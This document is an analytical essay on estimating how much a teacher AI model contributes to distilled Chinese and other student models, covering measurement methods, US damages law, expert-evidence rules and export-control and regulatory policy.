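*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reports an April 2026 test in which Z.AI's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Claude Opus 4.6, their alleged teacher. The test has ten scenarios in which a model must find and exploit a security flaw, including one that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. The flaws weren't public, so developers couldn't have trained for them. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1. Opus 4.6's loss to both models is a counterexample to a White House memorandum from the same month, which said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

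A student model can also overtake a teacher from the same company. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks this was largely because Sonnet was distilled well from Opus. A developer can keep only the teacher's best outputs, combine several teachers with different strengths, and then add reinforcement learning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation needs an existing teacher and so can't directly advance the state of the art. A student that overtakes its teacher must have got the extra ability from somewhere else, but the size of its lead doesn't determine how much it owes the teacher. Suppose the teacher scores 60 on a test and the student scores 65. The teacher contributed 20 points if the developer would have reached 45 without it, but only 1 point if the developer would have reached 64.

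### Cutting off access as an experiment

If American companies stopped distillation, we could watch what happened to the Chinese models. Something like this may have begun. Anthropic said in October that its safeguards were denying distillers at least 90% of the data, and by early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had fallen well behind. Qi reports that it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and ranked twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65.

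Too much else changed at the same time. Artificial Analysis had replaced its index with a harder one at the end of October, and the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version. In November the US government announced further limits on chip sales. American companies were also getting more help from AI in their own research. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months and names export controls as well as the crackdown on distillation. A model released a few weeks after access to the teacher is cut off can also still use data its developer collected earlier.

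Comparing developers that relied heavily on Claude with developers that hardly used it would help. Suppose, with invented figures, that the heavy users had been gaining 1.25 index points a month and slowed to 0.75 after the cut, while the light users slowed from 1.25 to 1.0. Shared problems such as chip limits would account for 0.25 points of the slowdown in each group, leaving another 0.25 points a month among heavy users as the estimated effect of losing Claude. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have slowed equally, which is doubtful if heavy users distilled because they had fewer chips. The estimate will also be too low if light users learn from the heavy users' open models, because the cut then slows them too.

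One could make the same comparison between skills by checking whether a developer's progress in coding slowed more than its progress in some ability it never asked Claude about. Either comparison would measure the effect of losing access now. Chinese companies already have strong models that can write training data for their successors, so losing access today might set them back less than never having had American models.

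CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as one of several ways around the chip shortage, along with smuggling chips and renting computers abroad. A company that lost one of these options might use the others more.

### From index points to months

Suppose we have somehow estimated that a developer would have scored 4 points lower on Epoch's index without the teacher. If it gains 1.25 points a month, it would need

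4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 months

to make up the loss. The 4 is invented, but the 1.25 is realistic: scaling01 estimates that Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year and Z.AI 16.2, or 1.15 and 1.35 a month. Both inputs matter a great deal.

| Points lost | Delay at 0.75 points a month | At 1.25 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 months | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.3 months | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 10.7 months | 6.4 | 4.0 |

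To estimate the delay, we divide the loss in capability by the speed at which the developer would improve without the teacher. The loss has to be in index points and measured after the company has adapted. A retraining experiment usually gives the loss on one benchmark before any adaptation, and a 4-point loss on the AIME isn't equivalent to a 4-point loss on the index. The speed we observe includes the teacher's help, so dividing by it makes the delay look too short. At 1.0 index points a month, a loss of 4 index points takes four months to recover.

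More importantly, the calculation assumes that losing the teacher lowers the developer's score only once. If the developer also improves more slowly from then on, the delay keeps growing. For example, if a developer gains 1.25 points a month with the teacher but 1.0 without it, and starts 4 points lower when it loses the teacher, then after a year it is 7 points lower (4 + 12 × 0.25) than it would have been and needs seven months to reach that level. After two years it is 10 points lower and needs ten months. If substitutes gradually replace the teacher, the delay shrinks instead. Interconnected's "temporary setback" and the agencies' "critical core" are in effect different predictions about how the delay changes over time.

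The delay to the developer also differs from the change in its distance behind the leader, which is usually measured by how long ago the leader had the same score. According to scaling01, Anthropic gains 18 to 25 points a year, depending on whether the trend includes Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released only to selected users. At that rate, 4 points are 1.9 to 2.7 months of Anthropic's progress, so the developer would fall that much further behind. The gap is longer if it is measured by how long the developer is forecast to take to reach the leader's present score. For K3, the usual measure gave about five months, but scaling01 expected Moonshot to take 8.6 months from Mythos Preview's release to match it.

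Epoch AI's estimate provides a rough check. If distillation makes a developer's computing go three times as far, and its effective computing would otherwise double every six months (an assumed rate), the teacher is worth log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months. If the doubling time is four months, the teacher is worth a little over six months. Both are longer than the 3.2 months in the example, which may mean that 4 points is too low, or that a company with good substitutes would keep most of the threefold saving without the teacher.

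Index scores are too uncertain to decide between them. scaling01's preliminary score for K3 was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At 1.25 points a month, that 4.3-point interval equals about three and a half months of progress, which is as long as the whole delay in the example.

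## Whether such estimates can carry weight in court and in policy

A provider that sues a developer for distilling its model has to show that the developer broke a legal duty, and proof that the developer used the model's outputs may be enough for that. To win more than nominal damages, the provider usually also has to show how much it lost or how much the developer gained, and both amounts depend on how capable the student model would have been without the teacher. Governments can act on weaker evidence than a court would accept, but some of their decisions also depend on how much the teacher contributed.

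### What each legal claim requires

Breach of contract is the simplest claim under US law. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. A developer who accepted such terms and trained a competing model on the provider's output broke them, however little the student learned. A developer who bought transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted them. A provider that proves only the breach gets nominal damages, often one dollar. To recover lost profits, it must prove them with reasonable certainty, which requires estimating how much worse the student would have been without the teacher's data and how many customers would have stayed with the provider as a result.

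A contract can avoid the problem by fixing the damages in advance. In 2024 the social network X adopted terms that charge $15,000 per million posts to anyone who collects more than a million in a day. At that rate, the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June 2026 would cost about $432,000, and the 151 million in its September count about $2.3 million. The logs would be the main evidence needed. Courts enforce these clauses only if the sum was a reasonable forecast of the harm, so the provider still needs a rough estimate of the harm when it writes the contract.

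A court may never need to estimate how much a product gained from disputed data. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a suit by the legal-research company Fastcase, which accuses Alexi of using licensed data to build a rival AI product. Alexi answered that the parties never intended the licence to prohibit this. If Alexi is right, how much the data improved its product doesn't matter for the contract claim.

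Trade secret claims are harder to win. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A model's parameters easily qualify. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, finds it much less clear whether outputs that any customer can buy qualify, or whether harvesting them is just reverse engineering, which the Act allows.

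The firm's main precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days, and the Eleventh Circuit held that this could be misappropriation even though no single quote was secret. On this reasoning, the number of outputs taken bears on liability regardless of what the defendant gained from them. The analogy is weakened by the fact that Compulife's website was meant for people. Millions of automated requests to an API may look like ordinary use, because APIs are meant for software. The provider would then have to rely on the false names and the breach of its terms.

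A provider that wins under the Act can recover its actual loss and any further unjust enrichment that the misappropriation caused, or a reasonable royalty instead. The enrichment might be the developer's extra profit or the development costs it avoided, but courts don't all accept avoided costs. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out an award of about $285 million in avoided costs, partly because the owner could still use and profit from its secrets, as the owner of a teacher model also can. The Act covers foreign developers if conduct in the United States furthered the misappropriation, and the Seventh Circuit applied this rule to Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, in 2024.

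Copyright is the least promising claim. American law protects only works with a human author, and *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) suggests that learning from Claude or GPT may not be infringement. If a provider did own protected text, the Copyright Act would let it recover its losses plus the infringer's profits "attributable to the infringement". To recover those profits, the provider would have to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer would have to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from other sources.

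| Claim | Does use alone establish liability? | What the money depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Yes, if the developer accepted terms that forbid it | The provider's provable loss, or a sum fixed in the contract |
| Trade secret misappropriation | No. The provider must also show a secret and improper means | The provider's loss plus the developer's remaining gain, or a royalty |
| Copyright infringement | No. The provider must also own protected text that the developer copied | Loss plus attributable profits, or statutory damages |

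The burden of proof may matter more than the choice of method. If neither side can show whether the teacher model accounts for 5% or 60% of the developer's profits, a provider that has to prove the share will recover little, while a developer that has to prove what came from elsewhere could lose nearly all of those profits. Some courts also shift the burden to the defendant in trade secret cases, once the owner has proved the defendant's sales.

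### The lawsuits so far

The courts have given little guidance on distillation. A Rutgers commentary describes *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in February 2025, as a coming test of whether extracting data from a generative AI system is misappropriation. The complaint accuses Pathway of a prompt injection attack, in which a user words a request to get around a model's instructions. In a distillation case, the provider would also have to show that the developer trained on what it extracted. More than a year later, Beck Reed Riden knew of no published decision directly on point, and Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise found no clear precedent.

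The most useful testimony came from *Musk v. Altman*, a dispute over OpenAI's charitable origins. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. His admission establishes use but not the amount. His remark about validation points to a possible defence, which Beck Reed Riden discusses, that the developer only compared its model with the teacher and never trained on the replies. Validation and distillation both produce large numbers of structured queries, so it is hard to tell them apart from the provider's logs. Training records could distinguish them, and a provenance test might. But even a student that never trained on the teacher's text owes something to the teacher if the developer used the teacher's verdicts to decide which version of the student to keep.

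A provider also needs evidence before it can ask for the developer's records. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI for good. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had failed to allege plausibly that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. A distillation suit could fail at the same point, although this case did not involve distillation. Provenance tests and account logs would be most valuable at this stage, because they can make an allegation of use plausible enough for the court to order the developer to disclose more.

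### When either teacher would have been enough

American courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's wrong. In the running example, the student scores 72 with both teachers' data, 70 with only A's, 68 with only B's and 40 with neither. Suppose the developer's profits at those scores would be $50 million, $47 million, $44 million and zero.

Without A's data the developer would have earned $44 million, so A is a but-for cause of $6 million of profit. B is a but-for cause of $3 million. If both providers sue and each recovers its but-for amount, the developer pays $9 million and keeps $41 million that it couldn't have earned without data from at least one of them.

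The but-for test can also attribute nothing to either teacher. Suppose one large customer would have bought any model scoring at least 65. The student would have reached 65 with either teacher alone, so neither is a but-for cause of the sale, even though the student would have scored far below 65 with neither.

Courts have faced this problem in cases where two people each start a fire, the fires merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough. Neither person could escape liability by pointing to the other, because courts asked whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss, not whether the house would have survived without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, drops the phrase "substantial factor" as confusing but keeps the result by treating each of several sufficient causes as a cause. It is uncertain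 whether a court would do the same in a distillation case. The Supreme Court treats but-for causation as the normal rule for federal statutes, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act refers to loss and enrichment "caused by" the misappropriation.

Even if a court treated both teachers as causes, it would still have to divide the money. Splitting the overlap equally, as the Shapley value does, gives $26.5 million to A and $23.5 million to B. A judge might think that division fair, but no experiment could show that it is correct.

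The right measure of the developer's gain depends largely on whether it was entitled to use B. If B is an open model whose licence allows this kind of training, the developer could lawfully have earned $44 million without A, and $6 million is a sensible measure of what it gained by taking A's outputs. Patent law has a similar rule. In *Grain Processing v. American Maize* (1999), the Federal Circuit refused to award lost profits because the infringer could easily have switched to a process that didn't infringe. If the developer took B's outputs unlawfully too, it has a much weaker claim to count them as its alternative. The court should then compare the student with the best model the developer could have trained lawfully, which might score anywhere from 40 upwards.

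### Whether it can, and whether it did

In suits over toxic chemicals, plaintiffs must prove both general causation, that a substance can cause their illness, and specific causation, that it did so in their own case. General causation is easy to prove for distillation. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 and many others show that a strong teacher's reasoning traces can greatly improve a student. Anthropic's own distillation experiments are also evidence of general causation. None of these experiments shows what Claude's outputs did for a particular version of Qwen, because the same teacher can help one student and harm another.

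Experts often have to infer from statistics about groups whether an exposure caused a particular patient's illness. If an exposure triples the risk of a disease, about two-thirds of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without it, so some courts accept that a given patient's illness was probably due to the exposure. Causation in a particular case is easier to establish for a model than for a person, because a developer with its data and code can, at least in principle, retrain the student without the teacher, while doctors can't rerun a patient's life without the exposure. A court should therefore be sceptical of a party that could have allowed this experiment but relies instead on averages from other people's models.

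### Getting the estimate admitted as expert evidence

Expert testimony estimating the teacher model's contribution must satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The judge must find that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury or judge decide the facts, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that the rule has stated this standard of proof explicitly since 2023 because many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh.

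In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five things a judge can consider in deciding whether a method is reliable. The list is flexible, and no single factor is decisive. The four approaches to measuring a teacher's contribution would do very differently:

| Factor | Retraining the student | Influence estimates | Provenance tests | Company-level comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
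| Testing | Good | Poor for a whole teacher | Good for use, none for amount | Poor |
| Peer review | Good | Good for the methods, little on whole teachers | Fair | Little |
| Error rate | Can be calculated | Unknown for a whole teacher | Known in experiments | Unknown |
| Standards | None agreed | None agreed | None agreed | None agreed |
| Acceptance | Wide | Disputed for large models | Growing | Wide for the statistics, not for the assumptions |

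These estimates differ in how well they can be tested. Retraining is a test that the other side can repeat. It can also check the predictions of influence estimates, but the available checks on large language models removed only small amounts of data. In the most relevant one, deleting the top-scoring examples had no more effect than deleting random ones. Researchers have tested provenance methods on many student models whose teachers they knew. Nobody can rerun the history that a company-level estimate describes, so the best available check is to predict what will happen when a company loses access to a teacher model and then see whether it does.

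**Peer review.** *Nature* published DeepSeek's comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning, and the main influence methods appeared at leading conferences. An expert can cite this work to support a method, but it doesn't validate the estimate for the student model in dispute. The expert will have produced that estimate for the trial, and it may not have been reviewed by anyone else. Judges are used to this, and usually ask whether the expert followed the published method or adapted it for the case.

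**Error rate.** An expert can calculate the chance error in a retraining experiment from the number of questions and training runs. Teacher A's 4-point contribution, measured with five runs per version, would be hard to distinguish from zero even on a 300-question test. Nobody knows the error rate for the sum of half a million influence scores.

Provenance tests often come with a false-positive rate, which is easy to misread. Suppose an investigator tests 200 models, 5 of which learned from the teacher, with a test that detects 80% of the models that did and wrongly flags 1% of those that did not. The test will flag about 4 models that learned from the teacher and 2 that did not, so about a third of the flagged models are false positives despite the 1% rate. Measuring that rate also requires models known not to have learned from the teacher, which are hard to find now that chatbot text is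 all over the web.

None of the four approaches has an agreed protocol like those laboratories follow for DNA testing. A court could write one for retraining, since most of the choices (matched compute, equal tuning, several seeds) are familiar and easy to state. An influence estimate depends on more obscure choices, such as the damping and the measure of behaviour, which can change the result without any obvious sign of error.

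Machine-learning researchers accept retraining as the benchmark for other methods. They use influence functions widely but disagree about how much to trust them on large models. Economists have long used difference-in-differences and similar comparisons, and courts often admit them. But a developer's expert would challenge the assumption here that heavy and light users of Claude would otherwise have slowed equally, and could well succeed.

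Expert testimony based on retraining the actual student model would probably satisfy Rule 702, but testimony based on retraining a small stand-in is more likely to be excluded. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of expert testimony that relied on studies of infant mice injected with huge doses of a chemical to explain an electrician's lung cancer. A judge may see a similar gap between a 1-billion-parameter experiment and a trillion-parameter product. An influence estimate should be admissible as a reason to run a particular retraining experiment, but I don't expect it to support a damages figure on its own.

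Provenance tests are suited to proving that a developer used another model's outputs. Company-level comparisons are most likely to be accepted for calculating damages, where courts tolerate more uncertainty. In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court allowed juries to make a reasonable estimate of damages when the defendant's wrongdoing had made a precise one impossible.

### The proposed rule for AI evidence

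The advisory committee has also considered a new Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert. It published a draft for comment in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" rather than "machine-generated" evidence and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The committee didn't recommend adopting this version and held it for further study.

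Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has poor prospects, though the law professor Jeffrey Bellin slightly overstates this when he writes that it "did not survive" public comment, in an abstract reproduced by Solum (2026) in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. The rule was missing from the proposals in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), which opened for comment in August. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium scheduled to consider whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date the rule could take effect more than three years away.

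The delay makes little difference to most estimates of a teacher's contribution, because an expert would present them and Rule 702 already covers any AI tools the expert relies on. Rule 707 would matter if, say, a provider's employee ran a watermark detector on the student's text and simply reported the score. According to the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. A provider that refused to let anyone else use its watermark key would have trouble showing that they do.

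### Choosing the method that suits the claim

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth warn about bad faith. Their warning applies to both sides of a lawsuit, since each could pick the attribution method that suits its claim and ignore negative results from other methods.

Suppose the teacher truly contributed 4 points, and twelve methods each estimate this with an independent random error of typically 3 points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 8.9 points and the lowest about −0.9. The provider's expert could honestly report the highest, and the developer's expert the lowest. Real methods from the same family share some errors, which would narrow the range, but they also have biases that could widen it.

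The choice of estimand gives the parties even more room to report different figures, because neither has to make an error. The provider could report teacher A's contribution as 30 points, and the developer could report it as 4.

Companies already cite flattering measures of their own contribution in public. Fudan University recounts how developers discovered that Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere, was built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. An employee explained that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing, and Anysphere's own training for the rest. Anysphere started from Kimi's parameters rather than distilling the model, but the same defence would be tempting in a distillation case. The share of computing is a poor measure of contribution, because Anysphere's training might have achieved very little without a strong model to start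 from.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that combining methods may give a fuller picture. Comparing the results could expose a suspicious choice of method, but averaging them wouldn't help a court, because a text-similarity score and a predicted loss of benchmark points measure different things. Settling the question and the method before anyone has seen a result is a better protection against such choices.

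### What a court could order

The judge could start by requiring the parties to agree on the quantity to be estimated, or by choosing it if they can't. Much of that choice is legal. For unjust enrichment, the judge would decide which substitutes the developer could lawfully have used and when the alternative training would have taken place. The experts would then set the benchmarks, the number of runs and the rule for handling failed runs, and file this plan with the court before training any models.

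An outsider making such an estimate would need access to the developer's data and code. Federal courts can order a party to produce data and can limit who sees it. In authors' copyright suits against OpenAI, the parties agreed in 2024 that the authors' representatives could inspect training data on a secured computer without an internet connection. For a retraining experiment, the developer could keep its data and code on its own machines while an outsider supervised the runs.

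The cost of an estimate has to be proportionate to the dispute. Training three versions of Olmo 3's 32B Think with five seeds each, as in the earlier example, would take 21 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $42 million, far too much for a dispute over $6 million. Rerunning only the stages after the teacher's data entered would cost far less. A court could also start with the training records and order a large run only if smaller ones suggest that the result would change the award.

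A Chinese defendant might refuse to disclose its data, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge can still order disclosure and, if the company disobeys, treat disputed facts as proved. An award based on those facts might be a fair response to the refusal, but nobody should cite it later as a measurement of what the teacher model contributed.

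A neutral expert would help with both access and the choice of method. Rule 706 lets the judge appoint one, and both sides can question that expert and call their own experts to challenge the findings. Judges seldom use this power, but it suits these cases because a developer may be more willing to show its training data to a neutral expert than to a competitor's consultant. The expert should have no financial ties to either company, which would exclude many of the people who understand large training runs.

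### What governments need to know

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". Fudan University, which is critical of the memorandum, reports that it accuses entities based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, and calls for companies and the government to share information and coordinate their defences. It also proposes exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable, while accepting that legitimate distillation is essential to the industry. Sharing information about suspicious accounts requires evidence of what those accounts are doing, but not an estimate of how much the resulting models improved.

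The agencies' September advisory went further. It describes distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build their models, as Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That is a claim about how much the models owe to distillation, and the agencies didn't need it to justify telling providers to look for fraudulent accounts. SCSP's case is more defensible because it rests on authorization. It treats distillation as a standard technique and objects to deception and evasion of access controls.

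SCSP also cautions that the exchange counts are the providers' own allegations, which nobody has independently verified. Its headline figure of at least 44.8 million exchanges is slightly below the 45.35 million total of the company figures it lists. The difference is too small to matter for policy, but a defence lawyer would question it in court.

Sanctions require stronger evidence than a warning but weaker evidence than a damages award. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a company by putting it on the Entity List if specific facts give the department reasonable cause to believe the company acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. The department doesn't have to estimate how much of a model's capabilities came from another model's outputs. A 2022 law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, sets a more demanding test. It covers foreigners who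 knowingly took part in or benefited from "significant" theft of American trade secrets, if the theft is likely to cause a significant threat to the country or has materially contributed to one. An official applying the law would need at least a rough idea of how much the theft contributed, and would also have to decide whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, which is unresolved.

Congress has considered measures aimed more directly at distillation. The day before the memorandum appeared, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) along with two bills on chips and the machines that make them, all by wide margins. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

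In July 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu. AsiaOne reports that the Americans warned that some of the collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. An agreement would have to define the forbidden conduct as something both governments could check, such as opening accounts under false names. The governments could agree to stop that conduct without agreeing on how much it had helped Chinese companies.

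Decisions about access and chips depend on how much a model gained from another model's outputs. If the aim of cutting off access is to slow Chinese developers, officials need to know how much delay would remain after all of them lost the teacher at once and adapted. Retraining one student without one teacher doesn't measure that. For chip controls, officials need to know how much computing the teacher's outputs can replace. If distillation lets developers get several times as much from each chip, limits on chip sales will slow them less than one would expect from the number of chips alone.

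The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's explanatory text includes operations used to generate synthetic data in that total, along with those used for pretraining and fine-tuning. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁴ for generating synthetic data therefore crosses the regulatory threshold.

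This is a measure of effort, and it can badly understate what a teacher contributes. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters (an invented figure) writes 400 billion tokens, the generation takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10²² operations

or less than 1% of the threshold, although the text could bring large gains in particular skills. The Act allows the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its results on benchmarks. For a regulator concerned about what a model can do, testing the student directly is more useful than working out where its abilities came from.

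| Decision | Quantity it needs | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Close an account | Whether its user is collecting training data | Provider's logs |
| Put a company on the Entity List | Whether it did something contrary to US interests | Logs, intelligence, provenance tests |
| Sanction significant theft | Conduct and a rough size of the benefit | The same, plus training records if available |
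| Cut off a whole country's developers | Delay after they adapt together | Comparisons before and after a loss of access |
| Adjust chip controls | Computing that the teacher's outputs replace | Retraining at several scales |
| Apply the EU threshold | Operations used in training and data generation | Developer's computing records |
| Impose safety requirements | What the student can do | Direct tests of the student |

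A government can sometimes decide without a good estimate. Suppose it values each month of delay to foreign developers at $200 million, and stricter identity checks would cost American companies $50 million. The checks are worth having if they delay those developers by more than a quarter of a month. A broad ban that cost $1 billion in lost sales would have to delay them by more than five months. With the assumptions tried earlier, the delay ranged from half a month to almost eleven months, so a better estimate wouldn't change the decision about identity checks but could easily change the one about the ban.
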